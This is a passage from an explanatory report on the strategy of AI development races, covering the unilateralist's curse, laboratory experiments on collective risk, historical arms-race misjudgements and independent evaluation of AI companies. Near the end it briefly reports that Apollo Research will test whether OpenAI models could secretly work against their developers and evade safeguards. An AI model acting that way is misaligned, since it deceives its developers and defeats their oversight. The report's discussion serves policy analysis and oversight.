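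This holds only if every other payoff grows by the same factor. In the deployment race in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, deploying has a fixed cost. In the earlier example, a player deploys if it thinks the prize is worth more than 1.1. A player that correctly valued the prize at 0.5 would not deploy. If it overestimated both the prize and the harm tenfold, it would value the prize at 5 and deploy.

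### Misjudging the rival

Two states can both know that C is 4 and still race. If A thinks there is a 75% chance that B believes C is only 1, A can be at most 25% confident that B will pause, which is too little for A to pause as well. If B thinks the same about A, both race and run a 15% risk. They might still race even if each learns that the other is worried about AI, because a worried state will also race if it expects its rival to.

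The opposite mistake is to trust a state that will race. Which mistake is worse depends on C. At a C of 4, a state loses 0.30 by racing against a rival that would have paused, and 0.13 by pausing against one that races. At a C of 2, the losses are 0.05 and 0.19, so misplaced trust is the worse mistake. This gives people who think a catastrophe would be only moderately bad a reason to distrust rivals that does not apply to people who think it would be terrible.

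Developers can also misjudge how careful they are compared with their rivals. In a 2023 essay for Time, Katja Grace of AI Impacts compares AI developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could cross by stepping carefully, but one person decides to sprint because he thinks he can do it more carefully than Bob, who might sprint anyway.

This is the belief behind the saviour premium, and when the harm is large, a very small error can be enough to make a player deploy. In the deployment race, if each player would lose 100 in a catastrophe and one player wrongly believes its AI is one percentage point more likely to be safe than its rival's, that player thinks going first avoids an expected loss of 1. That covers the deployment cost of 1, so the player would deploy even if the prize were worth nothing.

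### What overestimating the danger costs

Overestimating the danger can lead a state to hold back when its rival will not. In the first table, A's overestimate leaves it 0.13 worse off than if it had raced against B. People outside both states still gain from A's mistake, because it lowers the chance of catastrophe.

If everyone overestimates the danger, they may all give up benefits for too little safety. In the rough estimate based on Jones's work, a ten-year delay to an AI that would halve the death rate leads to the deaths of an additional 4.6% of the people alive today. Suppose governments agree to the delay because they think it will cut the risk of extinction by 10 percentage points, but it cuts it by only 2. In expectation, the delay then causes more deaths than it prevents, by about 2.6% of the population, or roughly 200 million people. This figure is only an illustration, because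 nobody has shown that AI would halve the death rate.

Overestimates can also reduce people's trust. If a researcher announces that the next AI system will be disastrous and nothing happens, governments may ignore the next warning, which could be right. A warning that states a probability should damage trust much less. Suppose a forecaster gives each of five new systems a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the forecaster is right and the risks are independent, there is a 59% chance that no catastrophe occurs. If the true risk is 1% each time, that chance is 95%. Five releases without a catastrophe should therefore raise the odds that the true risk is 1% rather than 10% by a factor of only about 1.6.

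The public may mistake a warning that worked for a false alarm. If developers fix a dangerous flaw because someone warned them, nobody sees the disaster it would have caused. People who issue warnings can protect themselves a little by stating a probability, a deadline and what would change their minds.

### The most optimistic developer decides

Even if developers' estimates of the risk are right on average, the most optimistic developer can still cause a catastrophe, because it may take only one to deploy a dangerous system. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes this problem for any group whose members can each take an action that affects everyone. One of its examples is the landowner who released rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many people could have done so, and it took only one who thought a few rabbits would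 do little harm.

In their model, everyone wants what is best for all and acts if they estimate that the action would do more good than harm. Suppose deploying an AI system is worth −1 to the world, and developers' estimates are normally distributed around that value with a standard deviation of 1. A developer deploys if its estimate is too high by more than 1, which happens 16% of the time. If five developers make independent errors, the chance that all of them hold back is 0.84⁵, or 42%, so at least one deploys 58% of the time. With ten developers, the figure is 82%.

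None of the five estimates is biased, but the highest is too high by about 1.16 on average, which is enough to make this harmful deployment look slightly beneficial.

Self-interest, which the model leaves out, makes the problem worse. If each developer also expected a private gain worth 0.5 on the same scale, each would deploy 31% of the time, and at least one of the five would deploy 84% of the time.

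Bostrom and colleagues assume that developers' errors are independent. AI developers probably share some errors, since they read the same research and use similar tests. The next table varies the correlation between any two developers' errors from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical).

| Correlation | One given developer favours deployment | At least one of five does | At least three of five do |
|---|---|---|---|
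| 0 | 16% | 58% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 41% | 11% |
| 1 | 16% | 16% | 16% |

Shared errors make it less likely that one developer will be unusually optimistic, but they also make a vote less useful. If five developers make independent errors, letting the majority decide cuts the chance of a harmful deployment from 58% to 3%. If their errors are identical, the vote is no more accurate than one developer's judgment, so agreement among developers is weak evidence of safety when they all relied on the same test.

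Developers that can't hold a vote can each require a higher estimated value before they act. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the best threshold when an initiative's value is as likely to be positive as negative and has the same standard deviation as the errors in estimating it. Each developer should act only if its estimate is above 0.54 when there are two developers, or above 1 when there are four. For the deployment truly worth −1, this would lower the chance that at least one of four developers goes ahead from 50% to 9%.

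A LessWrong post, *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, argues that thoughtful agents would show some of this caution without any rule. A developer's decision to deploy matters only if nobody else deploys. If the others would deploy whenever they thought it was safe, then the fact that none of them did means they all saw reasons for concern. Suppose each of five developers has evidence that is right 75% of the time, and deployment is as likely to be good as bad. If one developer has favourable evidence but assumes the other four have unfavourable evidence, the post's formula puts the chance that deployment is good at under 4%.

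This doesn't mean that developers should never deploy. If they all always held back, none could learn anything about the others' evidence from their restraint, and each would have a reason to act on its own evidence. In the post's equilibrium, developers with favourable evidence deploy only some of the time. With these numbers, the chance that somebody makes a harmful deployment falls from 76% to 43%. As the number of developers grows, that chance stays near 42%, whereas it would approach certainty if they simply followed their own evidence.

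This is an improvement, but it works only if a developer can learn from its rivals' restraint. A leader with a new system learns little from rivals that haven't built one yet. A commenter on the post points out that the analysis also fails if the errors aren't independent.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* uses the term "unilateralist's curse" differently, to mean the rush to deploy by developers who each think their own AI is safer. Demanding a bigger margin would not stop this rush, because a developer who thinks a rival is about to deploy a less safe system sees waiting as more dangerous than deploying.

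The curse also applies in reverse, when any one member can block something good. If a safety agreement is truly worth 1 to the world but needs all five developers to sign, at least one will wrongly refuse 58% of the time. The same would happen to a beneficial AI system if every developer could veto its release. A majority vote makes both errors less likely, provided the losers respect the result.

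Bostrom and colleagues concede that deferring to the group might not have improved history. Much progress came from people who defied their contemporaries, and they discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War when most colleagues with access presumably thought leaking them was wrong. They suggest that people may remember the successes of such mavericks better than their failures. For AI, it matters more that a mistaken deployment could be irreversible, while developers can usually reconsider a decision to wait.

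### The case that racers are mistaken

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accuse advocates of racing of underrating the danger, overrating the prize and misjudging rivals. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches the most competent humans at every kind of thinking.)

Their first complaint is that advocates treat the danger as the technical problem of making AI do what its developers intend. Solving that problem would not prevent a dictator from misusing obedient AI, a rival from starting a war to stop the winner, people from gradually handing power to machines because competition rewards it, or a series of smaller disruptions from adding up to a collapse. If technical failure and these four other dangers each had an independent 3% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total chance would be about 14%, but someone who considered only technical failure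 would estimate 3%.

Racing also makes safety work less useful. Much of that work is testing for dangerous behaviour, and there is little point in finding out that a system is dangerous if competitive pressure keeps the developer from stopping.

The prize is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology so large that its owner could dominate the world. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the first developer of AGI would automatically get one. The developer might need to be many generations ahead, and rivals could close the gap by copying its methods, stealing the system or sabotaging its data centres. Very fast progress might produce a big enough lead, but it would also make the developer more likely to lose control of the system, and then no country would have the advantage.

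They illustrate the argument by changing the payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma one step at a time:

| | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Greater danger | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Smaller prize | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

They intend only the ranking of these numbers to matter, but the ranking is enough to show that the third step is decisive. After the first correction, racing is still better whatever the rival does. After the second, holding back is as good as racing only if the rival is certain to hold back too. If the rival holds back, doing the same becomes better than racing only after the third step, which reflects what deterrence and cooperation could add. The conclusion in the table therefore depends on whether such measures would work, as well as on the two errors.

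The table may understate the danger, though, because the first correction lowers the payoff only when both race, and a lone racer can lose control too. In the example with a true C of 4, a lone racer caused a catastrophe 12.3% of the time, which was enough to make restraint the better choice when the other side also held back.

### The case for racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also quote the best-known advocates of the view they argue against. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that "the free world's very survival will be at stake" in the race to AGI. The investor Marc Andreessen argued that China sees AI as a tool for authoritarian control of its population, and that the greatest danger is China achieving global dominance in AI while the West does not. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title and calls victory imperative. In 2024, a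 commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme to build AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

The strongest version of their case holds even if everyone understands the risk perfectly. Roussel and colleagues never value a safe loss below 0, but permanent rule by a dictatorship with overwhelming military power could be far worse than getting nothing. Suppose a state values that outcome at −1, as bad as a safe win is good. The lowest C at which mutual restraint can hold then rises from 1.6 to about 4.2, so at a true C of 4 both states should race.

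Other arguments strengthen this case. If AI begins to improve itself, a small lead could quickly become decisive. Safety researchers may need more capable systems, both to study and to help with the research, so slowing AI could slow safety research too. If AGI would cure diseases and make people much richer, every year of delay harms people it would have helped. Someone might also think that a democracy would be less likely than a dictatorship to abuse a decisive advantage, so it matters who wins as well as how safely they do it.

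The opponents' doubts about a decisive advantage matter a great deal here. Suppose a rival's victory would lead to domination only half the time, and would otherwise leave the loser with half the value of a safe win. If the value of winning stays the same, the lowest C at which mutual restraint can hold falls to about 2.2, and a C of 4 again produces a trust game. The disagreement therefore depends partly on a question about military technology that neither side has settled. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say their own arguments on this point are not conclusive.

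Grace warns in Time that talk of an arms race helps researchers and investors who stand to gain from racing. Their motive is a reason to check their claims carefully, but it doesn't make the claims false.

The two sides also disagree about whether the rival's choice is fixed. In the example with a C of 4 and a safe loss worth 0, a state that is certain its rival will race does better by racing too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what to do in that case, because they think no rival is certain to race. They argued in mid-2025 that no race to AGI was yet under way, since governments were investing relatively little, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models were freely available. They feared that the United States could start a race by acting as if one had already begun.

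If B is more likely to pause when A does, the usual calculation is biased towards racing, because it assumes that B is equally likely to pause whatever A does. Suppose A is 25% confident that B will pause, which is below the 31% A needs for pausing to be the better choice. On the usual calculation, A's expected payoff is −0.08 from racing and −0.11 from pausing. But if B can see A's choice and would certainly race in response to racing, A's payoff from racing falls to −0.175. Pausing is then better, and A needs only about 16% confidence that B would pause too.

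## Experiments on cooperation under uncertain danger

In the models so far, developers compare payoffs and choose the better option. Researchers have tested whether people behave this way by having groups play games for real money, in which everyone loses if the group does too little to prevent the loss. Most of these experiments are about climate change, but the players' choice resembles a developer's because each player gives something up by holding back, and the danger threatens them all.

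### When the loss is more likely

In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues put students in groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, a student could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, all six kept whatever they had not paid in. If it fell short, they lost that money with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the version of the game.

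A fair share of the target was €20 each. The last two columns show what a player could expect to keep.

| Chance of loss if the group fails | Groups that reached €120 | If all pay a fair share | If nobody pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 of 10 | €20 | €4 |
| 50% | 1 of 10 | €20 | €20 |
| 10% | 0 of 10 | €20 | €36 |

People cooperated more when the danger was greater. For the groups that failed when the risk was 10%, paying would have cost more than the risk was worth, so their choice was not foolish. But half the groups still failed at 90%, where the game was a trust game in which everyone gained if all paid.

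Those groups fell only slightly short. Members of a group that raised €114 would have kept about €2 each on average, less than if nobody had paid anything. When a danger has a sharp tipping point, players who show almost enough restraint to avoid it can end up worse off than if they had shown none.

### When nobody knows where the danger begins

The players in that game knew exactly how much they had to pay. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) varied how well players knew the amount, to find how much uncertainty makes cooperation break down. They had found in 2012 that uncertainty about the size of the loss made no difference to cooperation, while uncertainty about the tipping point made it collapse.

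Five hundred students at the University of Magdeburg played the game once, in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group, regardless of who bought it. If the group's total fell below the tipping point, every member lost €15. Players had €11 to spend and another €20 set aside to cover losses. Before buying, they proposed a total for the group and pledged an individual contribution, but neither was binding.

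Suppose the tipping point is known to be 150 chips and the other nine players have bought 135. The tenth can buy the last 15 for €6 and avoid losing €15. If the loss were instead equally likely to be €10 or €20, the incentive to buy would be the same, because the 15 chips would still prevent an average loss of €15.

If the tipping point could be anywhere between 100 and 200, with every value equally likely, one more chip lowers the chance of disaster by only 1 percentage point. That reduction is worth €0.15 to the buyer (1% of €15), and every chip also pays each player €0.05. An expensive chip costs €1, so a self-interested player won't buy it. But the ten players together gain €2 from the chip, so the group would still do best to buy all 200 and be safe, which turns the game into a prisoner's dilemma.

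Barrett (2013) had worked out the theory of such tipping points for climate treaties. With these payoffs, cooperation can be an equilibrium only if the range of possible tipping points is no wider than the loss divided by €0.95, the net cost of an expensive chip. For a loss of €15, that is 15.8 chips. The results fitted the prediction closely:

| Tipping point | Value of one more chip to its buyer | Average bought by a group | Groups certain to be safe | Players who kept their pledge |
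|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | decisive | 151 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 154 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 117 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 113 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 77 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

In the 145-to-155 version, the other six groups had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss. When the range was 140 to 160, no group bought more than 139 chips, so all ten were certain to lose. The percentages are rough because each version had only ten groups, but the fall from 154 chips to 117 is too large to be due to chance.

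Players facing the wider ranges understood how many chips their group needed to buy to be safe. In the 140-to-160 version, they proposed an average total of 161 chips and pledged about 151 as a group, then bought far fewer. In the widest range, most players bought either no chips or only the ten cheap ones. Developers in the same position might announce ambitious safety plans, adopt the inexpensive measures and skip the costly ones.

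For AI, the tipping point could be the amount of safety work that a powerful system needs, or the level of ability at which people lose control of it. Nobody knows either to within 10%. One developer's extra month of tests would then have only a small effect on the risk, like buying one more chip.

A larger loss should make up for some of this uncertainty. By the same formula, a loss of €19 would have been enough to sustain cooperation in the 140-to-160 version, and a loss of €95 in the 100-to-200 version. Barrett and Dannenberg kept the loss at €15, so they did not test this prediction. If it is right, a government that expects a catastrophe to be vastly worse than a delay could hold back despite great uncertainty about where the danger begins. A company, which has less to lose, would need to know where it begins much more precisely.

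### Warnings that arrive partway through

Scientists may be able to narrow the range as a danger gets closer. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) tested whether a warning would rescue cooperation that had begun under great uncertainty. The 240 participants, recruited at the University of Western Australia, played a ten-round game like that of Milinski and colleagues, again in groups of six with $40 per player. A group that paid in too little was certain to lose 90% of its remaining money. Some groups received an unexpected warning after the fifth round.

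| What players knew about the tipping point | Average paid by a group | Groups that paid at least $120 |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly $120 | $119 | 90% |
| Between $0 and $240 | $101 | 30% |
| Narrowed halfway to $84–$156 | $109 | 40% |
| Narrowed halfway to $108–$132 | $124 | 70% |

The treatments in the first two rows repeat an earlier experiment by Dannenberg and others, in which groups paid averages of €121 and €101, so the effect of uncertainty has replicated well. Judging all groups against a $120 threshold exaggerates the effect somewhat, because the actual tipping point might be lower. Groups that never received a warning had, on average, about a 42% chance of escaping the loss.

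The precise warning clearly raised payments in the last five rounds. But the difference between 70% and 30% of groups could easily have arisen by chance, since each version had only ten groups. Only two of the ten groups with the precise warning paid the $132 that would have guaranteed their safety, although that was just $22 a player.

A warning may also reveal that the danger is closer than people thought. *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, a later, undated manuscript by the same three researchers, reports on 750 people who played online in groups of five. Every group told that the tipping point was 100 tokens, half of what its players had, paid in at least that much. Of the groups told only that it lay between 50 and 150, 80% paid in at least 100, and the average payment was no lower. Uncertainty therefore does not always reduce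 effort. It may not have done so here because the range was narrower than in the previous experiment.

When safety cost more, many groups fell short even when they knew the tipping point. Only 64% reached a known tipping point of 150 tokens, three quarters of their money. When groups knew only that the tipping point was between 100 and 200 tokens, 28% reached 150.

Other groups started with the range of 50 to 150 tokens and learned halfway through that the tipping point was around 150. They contributed much more from then on, but only 28% of groups reached 150 tokens after a moderately precise warning, and 36% after a very precise one. They had contributed about 60 tokens before the warning, so they needed 90 of the 100 they were still allowed to contribute. An AI developer that waits for clear evidence of danger could likewise have too little time left for the necessary safety work.

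In all these games, players who didn't know the exact tipping point knew that every value in the range was equally likely. AI developers don't have this information. According to *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns*, some studies find that groups do worse when the probabilities are unknown as well as the tipping point, while others find no significant effect.

### An experiment framed as an AI race

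In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, pairs of people recruited online played as rival technology companies. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved their company forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps and usually earned more. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which it had a 20% chance of ending each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won a £2 prize, or the players split it if they were level.

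A player that won or tied could suffer a setback that wiped out all its earnings from the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. The earnings below are expected values for a race of nine rounds, the average length under these rules.

| Maximum risk | Unsafe choices after round one | Each earns if both are always safe | Each earns if both are always unsafe |
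|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64.0% | £1.18 | £1.22 |
| 60% | 55.8% | £1.18 | £0.54 |
| 90% | 56.4% | £1.18 | £0.14 |

Before collecting the data, the researchers predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but the players weren't. Players chose unsafe development more often at 10%, but this is weak evidence that danger restrains people. The researchers added the 10% version later, and 69% of its participants were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% version and 43% in the 90% version. The effect of the maximum risk was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for nationality and other differences.

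The rules may explain part of this. Against a rival who is always safe, a player who chooses one unsafe round wins the whole prize instead of half. In a nine-round game, even with a maximum risk of 90%, that one round carries only a 10% risk of a setback and raises the player's expected earnings from £1.18 to about £1.99. A rival who expects this will want to play an unsafe round too, and each player then needs more unsafe rounds to stay ahead.

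A rival's behaviour predicted players' choices better than the level of risk did. The odds that a player would choose unsafe development roughly doubled if its rival had done so in the previous round, as one would expect in a trust game. The researchers caution that such associations do not prove that one choice caused the next.

The evidence that falling behind makes players reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The researchers looked for this effect only after their original predictions had failed. In one analysis, players who were further ahead were less likely to choose unsafe development after a round in which both players had chosen safe development. This result was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and it was not significant when the researchers left out first-round choices. In a simpler analysis that did not account for choices in the previous round, players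 who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose unsafe development. Also, a player that lost the race could not suffer a setback, which gave trailing players a reason to be reckless that developers would not have if a catastrophe harmed them all.

The risk in this experiment was private, so the results are limited evidence about shared harm. A reckless rival could not cause a setback for a player who always chose safe development, whereas a careless AI developer could ruin a careful one. People chose unsafe development more than half the time even though they alone would suffer any setback. The experiment does not show whether sharing the risk would make people more reckless, because caution would not protect them, or more careful, because their choices could also ruin someone else.

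### From small games to firms and states

Experiments like these are best at testing whether people respond to incentives as a theory predicts. Barrett and Dannenberg assigned students to the different ranges at random, so differences in character or wealth are unlikely to explain why cooperation collapsed when the range was 20 chips rather than 10. Historical comparisons are less clean, because no one can rerun a negotiation with a better-known danger.

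The numbers from these experiments don't carry over to AI. The researchers chose the prices that produce the limit of 15.8 chips, and nobody knows the corresponding prices for AI. Hurlstone and colleagues note the same problem with their own games, since they can't say whether half or three quarters of a player's money matches what countries would have to spend on the climate.

Using students is probably less of a problem than it seems. The 750 online players were 40 years old on average, and they too found an uncertain tipping point harder to avoid when safety was expensive. In *Cooperation in the face of thresholds, risk, and uncertainty*, Rocha, Schill and colleagues (2020) ran a fishing game with 256 Colombian fishers, who on average remained cooperative when they faced a tipping point. The fishers had experience of sharing a real fishery, which suggests that familiarity with a problem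 may help. But neither group had to answer to shareholders or voters, as the leaders of firms and states do.

The stakes differ even more, since the Magdeburg students could not leave with less money than they had brought. People who gamble with €15 may be far more careful when a country is at risk. The players also believed in the danger because the researchers had told them the rules. Rival developers may disagree about whether a tipping point exists, which should make cooperation harder than in the laboratory.

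Unlike most of these players, however, firms and states can sign binding agreements and punish those who break them. Barrett and Dannenberg think such penalties are necessary when the tipping point is too uncertain for fear of it to restrain anyone. Their example is the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, which uses trade restrictions to enforce cooperation. For AI, a deposit that developers forfeit if they skip safety certification could play the same role.

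## Misjudged rivals, and how estimates are checked and shared

States in real races, unlike players in laboratory experiments, have had to guess how far their rivals had got. Two highly consequential guesses in the twentieth century were wrong.

### The German bomb and the missile gap

The United States began building an atomic bomb largely because it feared Germany would get one first. Emery-Xu and colleagues think this fear partly explains why the Manhattan Project put speed ahead of safety. The physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and privately urged the government to delay so that scientists could run more calculations and tests. The team showed that this was improbable, but Teller and his colleagues kept worrying until after the first test in July 1945.

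In late 1944, Alsos, an American intelligence mission that followed the Allied armies through Europe, found that Germany had never come close to building a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project around then, but hardly anyone else did, and the first test took place two months after Germany surrendered. Albert Einstein, who had warned President Roosevelt in 1939 that Germany might build a bomb, told Newsweek in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the American one if he had known Germany would fail. Nobody seems to have spread the fear of a German bomb in bad faith, but it helped the project win funding that reached 0.4% of American GDP by 1944.

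The "missile gap" began with a deliberate exaggeration by the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, who claimed in October 1957 that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, Soviet leaders hoped the United States would think it was too far behind to compete and give in to their demands. Instead, the United States built missiles as fast as it could. The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union might have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. The Air Force stood to gain from a high estimate, since it would operate most of the missiles America built in response. John F. Kennedy also used the gap against his opponents in the 1960 election.

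By 1961, when satellite photographs had helped correct the estimates, the Soviet Union had 4 of these missiles and the United States had 40. The American force still grew to more than 1,000 by 1965. In both cases the programme lasted longer than the belief that had justified it, so it matters a great deal whether someone corrects a mistake about a rival before funding and institutions are in place.

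Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the United States might not have raced if the Soviet Union had backed up its claims. But the Soviet Union had only four missiles, so it could not have done this. An honest disclosure might have calmed the Americans by showing that they were ahead, but Khrushchev was trying to hide that.

### What knowing a rival's position does

In the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, the team with the highest capability minus safety always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck. If two states have net scores of *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first wins with probability

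*e*^(*mk*₁) / (*e*^(*mk*₁) + *e*^(*mk*₂)),

where *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race. A state that is 0.1 ahead wins 52% of the time if *m* is 1, 73% if it is 10 and 99% if it is 50.

In this model, revealing capabilities has two opposing effects. States that discover they are far apart compete less, because the follower has little chance and the leader can afford to be careful, while those that discover they are close cut corners on safety, because doing so could decide the race. When luck matters a lot, even evenly matched states gain little by cutting corners, so the first effect is stronger. In the main example, openness becomes more dangerous than secrecy once *m* is above about 6, the level at which a state with a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time.

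Armstrong and colleagues had found that openness is more dangerous when enmity (how much a team minds a rival's success) is high. Without luck, the formulas give these risks of disaster for two teams:

| Maximum capability (μ) | Enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

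So even without luck, openness can reduce the risk if losing doesn't matter much to the teams. In the bottom row, where capability counts for more and enmity is high, openness increases the risk. Complete ignorance is safest in every row, because a team that doesn't know its own position can't tell whether cutting corners would help. But real developers know at least roughly how good they are, so they can't choose complete ignorance.

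Decisiveness can also change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on nuclear fission. By 1942 the American government could forecast fairly accurately how long a bomb would take. It spent heavily on the project and, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, put relatively less into safety. If AI follows the same course, publishing who is ahead will become riskier as the race nears its end.

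The other cases Emery-Xu and colleagues give fit their theory. The launch of Sputnik showed the United States that it was narrowly behind in space and set off a race, while South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret without provoking its neighbours to do the same. But Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate the model, so they are weak tests of it. The missile gap also fits poorly, because much of that race was about building more missiles, while the model is about being first to a new technology.

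### Trading knowledge for restraint

A leader can also persuade a follower not to pursue one dangerous technology by sharing other discoveries in return. *The IAEA Solution* analyses this bargain and takes its name from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites and promotes peaceful nuclear technology. When the prize for winning is large, the bargain can prevent a race only if the gap between the rivals is neither too large nor too small. Presumably a follower that has almost caught up would rather try to win, and a leader that is far ahead has no need to bargain.

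Paying the follower can work less well than sharing discoveries with it, because a leader might stop paying once it was safely ahead, and the follower could not punish it. Shared discoveries keep the follower strong enough to resume the race if the leader breaks its word. The bargain doesn't need perfect monitoring by either side, which is encouraging for AI, where inspectors would probably miss some violations.

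American policy is moving in the opposite direction. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers on 16 November 2026, and that China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Amodei also wants the United States to keep its export controls while coordinating with China on safety. The controls could preserve an American lead, but they leave the United States with less to offer in exchange for Chinese restraint.

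### Information about capability and about danger

Learning how far ahead a rival is and learning how dangerous the technology is can have very different effects. In the earlier example, two states face a harm ratio (C) of 4 and a 15% risk. If they discover that they are equal, each will pause only if it is at least 31% confident that the other will too. If they discover that one leads by 0.2, both pause without needing to trust each other. If two equal states instead learn that the risk is 30%, and that racing brings no more speed than they thought, each should pause whatever the other does.

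News about danger therefore looks safer to share, since it can push both sides towards restraint without showing who is ahead. But it doesn't always lead to restraint. In Gan's model, companies sped up when safety research became less productive. Many disclosures also combine news about danger with information about who is ahead. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind recent encryption standards. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but by announcing it Anthropic both warned of a danger and showed rivals how capable its models were.

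OpenAI has published figures on how its models' perplexity, a measure of how badly they predict text, has fallen over time. According to Mowshowitz, in *AI #196*, OpenAI asked other companies to do the same and proposed using the measure to pace development. An agreement to slow down needs some such measure to show who is breaking it. Without an agreement, the same figures could show companies that they are closely matched.

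### Why people shade their estimates

A developer has reasons to understate the danger of its own system, since a low estimate lets it release the system sooner and stay within its own risk limits. It can also gain by exaggerating the danger of AI in general, because a frightening technology sounds valuable to investors and strict rules can keep out competitors. David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's proposals "regulatory capture", meaning rules that only large companies can afford.

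Sacks gives the example of small custom models, whose makers could not afford to comply. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* explains that Amodei's proposed law would apply only to the leading companies, so these makers would be exempt. The law could still make it harder for a new company to join the leaders. Investors are another possible audience for Amodei's proposals. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) points out that Anthropic had raised $81.3 billion by listing its shares 11 days before he published them. The timing alone doesn't make his claims wrong.

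Governments exaggerate a rival's progress to justify spending, as the Air Force may have done, or exaggerate their own to discourage competitors, as Khrushchev did. They may also play down dangers that would call for rules they dislike. Campaigners for a slowdown get more attention when they give high estimates of the danger, and their opponents have the same incentive to exaggerate the harm from delay. All of them may be sincere, because people who already hold a belief are more likely to take a job promoting it.

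Readers can allow for some of this by asking how likely the speaker would be to make the same claim if it were false. Suppose one in five AI systems has a serious flaw. If a company approves every sound system and 60% of the flawed ones, its approval lowers the chance of a flaw only from 20% to 13%. Approval from an outside evaluator who approves only 10% of the flawed systems lowers it to about 2%.

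### Who could correct them

Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that much safety testing still happens inside the companies that build the systems. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that companies also accept embedded evaluators, outsiders with continuing access similar to an employee's. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, lists conditions for making these evaluators credible: AI companies should not own or govern them or have other significant business with them, payment should not depend on the findings, and the evaluators should control what they publish.

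Anthropic acted first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with the consultancy Accenture, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in such evaluation over five years. Accenture earns money by helping businesses deploy AI, so its independence will need closer scrutiny than that of a nonprofit like METR. Anthropic concedes in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there are no standards yet for what evaluators should see and no settled way to fund them.

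Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had promised in September to match Anthropic's pledge. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each of which has its own task. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. This is valuable work on unreleased systems, but the evaluators have less access than Altman promised. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee whom the company has not approved in advance. A critic, Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale, said that none of the evaluators could read the company's internal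 messages.

OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen the arrangement and that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's commitment. Evaluators with narrow tasks can still correct a company's claims about those tasks. They are much less likely to find a danger that nobody asked them to look for, or to tell a rival whether the company is secretly speeding up.

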